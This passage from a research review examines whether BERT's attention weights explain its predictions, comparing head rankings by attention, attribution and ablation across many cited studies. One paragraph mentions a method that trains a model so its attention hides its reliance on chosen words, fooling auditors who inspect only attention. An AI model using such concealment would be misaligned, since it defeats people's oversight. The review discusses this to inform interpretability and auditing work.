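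Guo and Sheridan are also unclear about the order in which they removed heads under the entropy ranking. They first say that low-entropy heads count as important, but they describe the reversed ranking as removing "the most informative (i.e., high-entropy) heads first".

Even updated entropy scores wouldn't measure whether a head attends to the right token. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruning a model's feed-forward neurons raised average entropy by only 0.17 nats, but a head that normally attends to the name the model should output then put 0.65 of its attention on the wrong name.

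### Removing heads by attention pattern

Attention weights can predict the effect of removing heads quite well when researchers consider both where the attention goes and how concentrated it is. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) studied a BERT-large model that answers questions about a passage. They sorted its 384 heads into four groups by how much attention they give to nearby tokens, distant tokens, and special tokens or punctuation. They then disabled one group at a time, without fine-tuning, either by setting the attention weights to zero or by spreading them evenly over all tokens.

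| Group disabled | Share of heads | Accuracy with zero attention | Accuracy with even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.85% | 82.85% |
| Diagonal (mostly nearby tokens) | 26% | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical (a mixture) | 34% | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Dense (spread widely) | 26% | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Vertical (mostly special tokens and punctuation) | 13% | 81.42% | 53.17% |

The diagonal and dense groups are about the same size, but removing the diagonal heads made the model useless, while removing the dense heads lowered accuracy by only three points. This supports the assumption behind confidence scores, that focused heads matter more than diffuse ones. The vertical heads are an exception. Many of them also concentrate their attention, so a confidence score that includes special tokens could rank them highly, although the first accuracy column shows that removing them does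 little harm. Excluding special tokens from the score would correct this by moving these heads down the ranking.

These results are for large groups of heads, so they don't show that every diagonal head matters. The model may rely on only a few of them, or it may still perform well after losing any one of them but not after losing all of its information about neighbouring words.

In all four groups, spreading attention evenly did more damage than zeroing. This is probably because a head attending to SEP adds very little to the model's vectors, since SEP's value vectors tend to be short. Forcing the head to attend evenly makes it add the average of all the value vectors at every position, which can disrupt the rest of the model. The choice of method also changes the ranking. The vertical group is the least important with zeroing, but ranks well above the dense group with even attention.

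### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues disabled BERT-base's heads one at a time on MNLI and found that most made little difference. In a translation model, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads had a statistically significant effect when disabled, and in half of those cases the translations improved. They also reduced one BERT layer at a time to its single best head. This changed accuracy by between −0.96% and +0.10%, and none of the changes was significant.

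Each layer can lose 11 of its 12 heads if the other layers stay intact, but accuracy on MNLI falls sharply once more than about 40% of the heads across the whole model are removed.

Michel and colleagues then ranked heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, and removed them in that order. Ranking by the Taylor score, which only estimates those effects, gave better results. Hao and colleagues also found that ranking heads by the change in accuracy worked much worse than ranking them by attribution.

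This is probably partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. On Hao and colleagues' 200 examples, accuracy can change only in steps of half a percentage point, so many heads must tie or differ by a single example. The loss changes even when no predicted label does, and a gradient-based score can use that information. The single-removal ranking would be fairer if it used the change in loss instead of accuracy.

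### Random removal and fine-tuning

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads from BERT-base at random, fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), and averaged the results over three random selections. Average accuracy on four tasks fell from 89.9% to 89.0% with half the heads removed, to 87.0% with 70% removed, and to 82.9% with 90% removed.

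Choi and colleagues apparently didn't fine-tune after pruning with the scores discussed above, so comparing the two studies gives a rough idea of how much fine-tuning repairs. Here are the results with half the heads removed:

| Task | Unpruned (Choi and colleagues) | Random (Choi and colleagues) | Taylor score (Choi and colleagues) | Random, then fine-tuning (Budhraja and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
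| MNLI | 84.57 | 67.32 | 78.67 | 83.02 |
| QQP | 91.27 | 66.25 | 85.91 | 90.90 |
| QNLI | 91.54 | 67.53 | 82.68 | 90.04 |
| SST-2 | 92.43 | 78.74 | 87.27 | 92.00 |

On all four tasks, removing heads at random and then fine-tuning gave a better model than choosing the heads carefully and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. With 90% of the heads removed, Budhraja and colleagues' model scored 75% on MNLI, compared with about 60% for a model pruned using Hao and colleagues' attribution ranking.

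Removing heads tests how much the trained model relied on them, but if the model is then fine-tuned, the test measures how easily it can learn to do without them. Someone who wants a smaller model cares mostly about how well it recovers, and for that purpose it may not be worth computing a ranking at all. A good explanation of the original model's predictions has to reflect how much the model relied on each head, so success after fine-tuning isn't evidence that the missing heads were unimportant.

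Budhraja and colleagues also looked for heads that compensated for the removed ones. They found none that stood out, since the average change in attention parameters during fine-tuning differed by less than 10% between any two layers.

Earlier studies had rated BERT's bottom layers as more important than its top ones, but Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent difference between removing all the heads in the top layers and removing all those in the bottom layers. Removing all the heads in the middle layers hurt performance more than removing those in the same number of layers from the two ends in 14 of 16 comparisons. BERT gives most of its attention to SEP in many of these middle layers, so a confidence score that leaves out SEP would rank many of their heads low, even though BERT recovers least well from losing those layers.

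Gaps between the pruned layers can also help. Removing all the heads in the six odd-numbered layers left average accuracy at 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for the top six layers and 87.0% for the bottom six. (The even-numbered layers gave 87.3%, so the advantage isn't consistent.)

This may help explain why two tests of the Taylor score disagree. Michel and colleagues could remove half of BERT's heads on CoLA without a noticeable loss. When Choi and colleagues did the same, the CoLA result fell from 76.69 to 59.48, or from a correlation of about 0.53 to 0.19 if the table rescales it as described above. Michel and colleagues rescale the Taylor scores within each layer, which keeps a layer with low scores from losing nearly all of its heads, but Choi and colleagues' formula has no such step. Their Taylor scores for CoLA run from 0.01 to 0.06 in the first layer and from 0.59 to 1.00 in the last,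 so pruning mostly removed heads from the lower layers. How well the same score does in a removal test can therefore depend on how the researcher compares heads in different layers.

### Redundant heads and backup heads

Redundancy can hide the importance of whole groups of heads as well as single ones. Guan and colleagues found that zeroing the vertical heads lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and zeroing the mixed group lowered it by 9.5. Zeroing both lowered it by 26.0 points, more than twice the sum, so one group can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other.

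Some heads do more after another is removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a language model that completes sentences by repeating a name from earlier in the text. After the researchers disabled the three heads that normally copy the name, backup heads that had contributed little began to push the model towards the same answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this compensation is widespread but incomplete. The researchers disabled individual heads of the language model Pythia-1B and measured the effects over a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads, especially those in the later layers, subsequent parts of the model made up for some of the loss.

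Removing a head may change almost nothing because another head takes over its role. An attribution method that describes the intact model can still correctly give that head a high score, so a mismatch between attribution and single-head ablation does not always mean the attribution is wrong.

Removing many heads at once reduces this problem. Yang and colleagues removed a random quarter of the heads 3,000 times. A head's importance is the average loss of accuracy in the trials that included it:

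$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\,h\in S_n} D(S_n)$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of heads removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the resulting drop in accuracy, and $N_h$ is the number of trials in which head $h$ was removed.

Suppose heads A and B do the same job, and accuracy falls by 20 points only if both are missing. Removing one head at a time gives each of them a score of zero. Suppose each trial instead removes a random quarter of the heads, and a head's score is the average accuracy drop in the trials without it. B is missing in about a quarter of the trials without A, so A scores about 5. A head that does nothing scores about 1.25, because A and B are both missing in about one-sixteenth of the trials without it. This method therefore ranks A and B above the useless head.

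Scoring a head that belongs to a larger group of interchangeable heads requires removing more heads per trial. If five heads do the same thing, the four other than the one being scored are all missing in only 0.4% of trials that remove a quarter of the heads, but in 32% of trials that remove three-quarters. This fits a result from *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which scores heads in a similar way. When each trial removed more than half of the heads, the scores could be used to find smaller sets of heads that could account for the model's behaviour equally well.

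Even these scores miss some effects of removing heads together. Yang and colleagues found that disabling a set of heads that attend to nearby parts of a video did more damage than disabling the same number of top-ranked heads. Each short-range head matters only moderately, but together they pass information over long distances across layers, and removing them all stops this. Scores for individual heads can't represent this combined effect, whether they come from attention, attribution or ablation.

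### Learned gates

An optimizer can also search for sets of heads that the model can do without. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and left the model's own parameters unchanged. They first fitted the gates to make the model perform as well as possible on a task, then refitted them twice from that starting point, with a slight pressure towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in the other.

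A head helps with the task if its gate stays high despite the pressure towards 0, and hurts performance if its gate stays low despite the pressure towards 1. If the gate follows the pressure in both directions, the head doesn't matter. Nam and colleagues switched heads off to check these labels, and performance changed in the predicted directions.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, and repeated the fitting with 10 random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or hindered performance in at least one run, but far fewer did so in every run. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads helped with a grammar task in at least one run, but only 1.2% helped in all 10. Results were more consistent for mathematics, where 38.3% of the same model's heads helped in every run.

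Every run used the same model and only the fitting of the gates varied, so the differences suggest that several sets of heads are each enough for the task. If BERT works similarly, there may be no single correct ranking for attention or attribution to match, because whether a head is needed depends on which others are present.

### A small test on a BERT relative

Bouger and colleagues used ablation to check their influence score on the DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injection. The score multiplies a head's push towards one of the two labels by its share of the model's internal vectors. They ranked heads by the full score, by the push alone and by the share alone, and disabled each ranking's top six. They did this separately for heads prominent in correctly detected attacks and heads prominent in correctly accepted harmless prompts.

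| Heads ranked on | Full score: drop in F1 | Push alone: drop in F1 | Share alone: drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Accepted harmless prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

F1 combines the share of attacks the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The full score found the most damaging heads for detected attacks, but the push alone did better for harmless prompts. All the effects were small, with at most 273 newly missed attacks out of roughly 10,000 in the data. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensated for the removed ones. They don't report results for removing six random heads or for an attention-based ranking, so the test doesn't show how much better their score is than either.

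### What replaces a missing head

Most of these tests set a head's output to zero, which can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose one number in a head's output is 5.0 for positive reviews and 5.2 for negative ones. The later layers were trained with values near 5, and only the difference of 0.2 carries information about the review. Setting the output to zero removes that information, but it also shifts the later layers' input by about 5, so a drop in accuracy may be due to the shift rather than the lost information.

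Replacing the output with its average, 5.1, removes the information with almost no shift. Yang and colleagues did this, averaging over training examples and positions. The experiments on Pythia-1B instead used resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a different text, so the later layers receive a value the head actually produces.

Zeroing also favours some attribution methods over others. The Taylor score estimates the effect of setting a head's output to zero, and self-attention attribution follows a path that starts from zero attention, so both measure something close to what the test measures. Conductance measures the change between a baseline text and the real one. If the head in the example outputs 5.0 for a baseline of padding tokens and 5.2 for a negative review, its conductance reflects only the change of 0.2, whereas zeroing would remove the full 5.2.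 Conductance could therefore do badly in a zeroing test even if it correctly measured that head's contribution to the change in the prediction.

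## What does disagreement mean for using attention as an explanation?

If attention and attribution rank BERT's heads differently, attention weights may still be a good explanation, because the attribution could be wrong or the two scores could measure different things. A high correlation wouldn't prove that attention is a good explanation either, since both scores could be wrong in the same way. Researchers have argued since 2019 about what such comparisons prove, but they have mostly compared scores for words rather than heads, in networks older than BERT, so only parts of that argument apply to head rankings.

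### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace mostly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then combines these vectors into one for the classifier. On ten datasets, they compared each word's attention weight with the size of the prediction's gradient for that word. The average Kendall's tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and label. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between positions before the attention layer.

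Jain and Wallace then froze a trained model's word vectors and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. A few words probably identify the positive cases, and moving attention off them changed the prediction.

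In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test, asking whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. In trained text classifiers, they set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged for roughly 86% to 91% of texts.

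That could just mean that several sentences were each enough for the decision, so they also removed items in ranked order until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by each weight times its gradient, the product that the Taylor score sums over a whole head, often did slightly better still. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is the problem.

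### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiment with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained attention layer would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire new models to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights.

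On some tasks, a model can have very different attention from the original and still perform about as well. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. On the diabetes task, a similar difference lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

They also used each model's attention weights, held fixed, in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with even weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. They conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about the words. The result shows that the weights mark words useful for the task, but those weights could still have made little difference to the original model. In distinguishing two types of anemia,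 the imitating model's weights worked as well as the original's.

Another of their tests undermines part of the evidence on both sides. When they trained the BiLSTM with equal attention weights, F1 fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets. We can't learn much about whether attention explains predictions from a model that hardly needs it, so they dropped those datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible (it makes sense to people) or faithful (it reflects what the model used). The alternative models don't make attention less plausible, but they should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

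### The case for using attribution instead

Bastings and Filippova ask what the explanation is for and who will use it. In most of these studies, the implied user is a model developer who wants to know which words mattered. Methods such as integrated gradients follow the whole computation from the words to the prediction, while attention weights describe only one point in it. Computing a gradient takes little code and one extra backward pass, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention. Bastings and Filippova point out that a researcher who checks attention against gradients already has the gradients and could use those instead.

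The same reasoning applies to measuring how much each head contributes, since the Taylor score also takes little compute. It doesn't apply to finding out what a head attends to, because a contribution score doesn't include that information.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that attribution methods have limits. Deleting words to measure their effect can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and a list of scores for separate words can't fully explain how a model combined them. They also accept that attention may be useful for other goals and users. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with the help of attention trained on human annotations.

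### What carries over to BERT

The three studies from 2019 didn't test multi-head self-attention. Serrano and Smith specifically warn that it could behave differently.

The problem of mixed positions also applies to BERT, and is worse there because every layer mixes information again. The point about alternative weights applies only partly, because such weights aren't guaranteed to exist for short inputs and a BERT head may be unable to produce them.

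Attention matters much more to BERT than it did to many of the models in the original dispute, so the finding that some models barely need attention doesn't apply to it. A BiLSTM's recurrent encoder moves information between words before the attention layer, but in BERT only the attention heads move information between positions. Forcing some groups of these heads to attend evenly made Guan and colleagues' question-answering model useless.

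Attention is also a smaller part of the computation in BERT than in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM. Everything that reaches the BiLSTM's classifier passes through the attention layer, whereas BERT's residual connections carry information around the heads. Even a perfect account of BERT's attention would therefore leave out much of what the model does.

### The case against rank correlation

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the comparison on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They ranked the tokens of 500 texts per dataset for each of three training runs. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout as the attention score and compared it with five attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to predictions on masked versions of the text. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate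 Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit.

Averaged over their five datasets, Kendall's tau was as follows for some of the pairs:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.09 | 0.47 |
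| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.48 | 0.82 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with DeepLIFT about twice as well as integrated gradients did. If low agreement with DeepLIFT ruled out attention as an explanation, it would rule out integrated gradients too. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, hardly agreed. The only pairs with moderate agreement were those in which one method builds on the other.

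Neely and colleagues therefore want researchers to stop using rank correlation to judge attention. Their argument is strong for DistilBERT but weaker for the BiLSTM. On film reviews, the BiLSTM's attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, and attention agreed less well with them, much as Jain and Wallace had found.

They give two further reasons. First, explanations can look similar and still have uncorrelated rankings. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly every method highlighted "technically", but the average tau was only 0.01. This is a good reason to measure the overlap between the top items as well as the correlation, but it doesn't show that all comparisons are useless. Second, they doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together create a contradiction, neither is clearly more important. Ranking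 heads that do the same job raises a similar problem.

As an alternative, they propose trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. This tests whether an explanation is plausible. If a model relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation will highlight that word and look wrong to the people judging it.

Studies of heads should also compare attribution methods with each other. If conductance and the Taylor score correlate at only 0.3 on a given model, a correlation of 0.3 between conductance and confidence is not evidence against confidence in particular. Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, treat disagreement among general-purpose methods as a reason to develop methods that use the Transformer's structure, such as its heads and residual connections.

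### What a correlation can and can't prove

Suppose a researcher could measure how much each head really matters by some agreed test. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between attention ($A$) and attribution ($B$), and $r_{BT}$ the correlation between attribution and the true effects ($T$). The correlation between attention and the true effects must then lie in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BT} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}$$

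This holds for Spearman's correlation as well as Pearson's. The range is very wide for realistic values:

| Attention with attribution | Attribution with true effects | Possible range for attention with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.15 to 0.99 |
| 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.71 to 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

In the first row, attention could be useless as a guide to which heads are important, even though it agrees fairly well with attribution and attribution is a fairly good guide. In the second, the two don't agree at all, but attention could be just as good a guide as attribution if each score captured a different half of what makes a head important. Agreement guarantees that attention has some value only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1.

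Two methods can also agree because they share an error. Attention weights and hidden token attribution both leave out the lengths of the value vectors, so they agree closely even on tokens that add almost nothing to a head's output. Agreement across all 144 heads can also come from depth alone, if both methods give higher scores to heads in the same layers.

The methods can disagree without either being wrong, for example because they measure different things. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods explain the same quantity and use the same baseline, path and way of altering the input. Attention confidence and entropy have no target, baseline or path, so comparing them with conductance can't meet this condition.

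The other possibility is that the attribution is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution partly by whether it predicts the effects of interventions. It criticizes gradient methods because sensitivity to a tiny change may not match the effect of a large one, and perturbation methods because their baselines are unlike the training data. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for a model's internal features with measured causal effects. Most associations between the two were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

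*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a theorem that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness and a criterion similar to faithfulness together, which makes a perfect method unlikely. When attention and conductance disagree, researchers therefore need a third measurement, such as ablation, to find out which is the better guide.

### Three claims about a head

Attention weights are better evidence for some claims about a head than for others. Suppose a fine-tuned BERT labels "The film was not good" as negative, and one head in the ninth layer has a large attention weight between "not" and "good".

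Attention weights are the right evidence for a claim that the head attends from one word to the other, because they directly record how much weight it gives each position. The researcher should test the claim on many sentences with negation and compare the head with a simple rule, such as always attending to the previous word. If the head is in a late layer, the researcher should also check that the two positions still mainly represent those words.

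Attention weights aren't enough to show that a head contributes a lot to the negative label, because they contain no information about the label, the value vectors or how later layers respond. Showing this requires an attribution score for that label, or an ablation experiment that measures how much the output changes without the head.

The claim that the model chose "negative" *because* this head combined "not" with "good" needs still more evidence. A researcher could run the model on "The film was very good", take the head's output and insert it into the original run. If the claim is right, the prediction should move towards "positive", and inserting the outputs of other heads should move it less. Ablation alone would show that the head matters, but not that it matters because of the information it carries about negation.

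Clark and colleagues' findings about grammatical heads concern where heads attend, while Jain and Wallace's experiments concern why a model made its decision, so both can be right. Recent work still treats the wider question of whether attention explains a model's decisions as open. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) calls the faithfulness of attention weights contested and proposes a model that keeps attention's contribution separate from that of the feed-forward networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) expresses more scepticism about attention maps as causal explanations.

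### Attention as a useful signal

Attention weights can still be useful inputs to an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues for building them into established explanation methods, and points to heads that follow fixed positions or grammatical relations.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which tokens people consider important. It uses 24 numbers per token from BERT-base's last layer, namely each head's attention from CLS to the token and from the token to CLS. Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third, using only texts that BERT classified correctly. These are the F1 scores for matching the tokens that human annotators marked:

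| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet did best on all three tasks, and even plain attention did slightly better than integrated gradients. On the grammar task, random choice beat all 12 existing methods, so their ranking on that task means little. Attention weights contain information about which words people find important, and a trained combination of heads extracts more of it than averaging the heads does.

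But these scores measure plausibility, which can differ greatly from faithfulness, as one of Mihaila's own experiments shows. On hate speech, a version of ExpNet that used only attention from the tokens to CLS scored 0.503, better than the full version. In BERT's last layer, those weights can't affect the prediction, so the features that best matched human judgement on this task had no influence on the decisions they were supposed to explain.

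A model can also be deliberately trained so that its attention weights mislead. Bastings and Filippova describe a method that lowers the attention on chosen words while the model continues to rely on them, so an auditor who looked only at attention would miss that reliance. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that some tokens, especially the first, receive excessive attention.

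### The case for intervention

Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that attention maps are good for forming hypotheses, but only changing a head can show whether it drives the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, researchers suppressed 32 heads linked to toxic language. Toxic outputs fell by 34% to 51%, much more than when they suppressed random heads. This is better evidence than an attention map because the researchers predicted what would change and then caused that change by suppressing the heads.

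Kadem and Zheng list unrealistic model states and backup heads as limits. They also point out that some heads have several functions, so an experiment may show that a head matters without showing which function is responsible. Ablation also tests only whether a head is necessary, not whether it is sufficient to explain the behaviour.

(Their survey quotes a correlation of 0.28 between gradient-based and ablation rankings of BERT's heads, and credits it to Serrano and Smith. That study didn't test BERT, so the figure isn't usable evidence on how the rankings compare.)

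### What a careful study should report

Small choices can reverse a ranking of heads, so a study that compares attention with attribution should report enough for someone else to reproduce both rankings:

- The formula for the attention-based head score, including which rows and columns it uses, how it treats CLS, SEP and padding, and how it averages over texts. "Average attention" is not enough.
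- The target of the attribution, such as the difference between two logits, and whether it is for the predicted label or the correct one. The ablation test should measure the same quantity.
- The baseline, the model's output for that baseline, the number of steps and the remaining numerical error.
- The point at which the calculation drops the sign, if it does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that a method can be better at identifying the direction of an effect and worse at identifying its size, so it helps to report the two separately.
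- The average correlation within layers as well as the correlation across all heads, the overlap between the top heads, and the overlap expected by chance. The agreement between two attribution methods on the same model gives these figures a point of comparison.
- An ablation check of both rankings, with random heads as a control. The study should state what replaces a missing head's output, whether the researchers removed heads singly or together, and whether they retrained the model afterwards.

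One ablation check may not be enough. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently. If confidence scores better when heads are set to zero, and conductance scores better when the heads' outputs are replaced with outputs from another text, the study should report both results.
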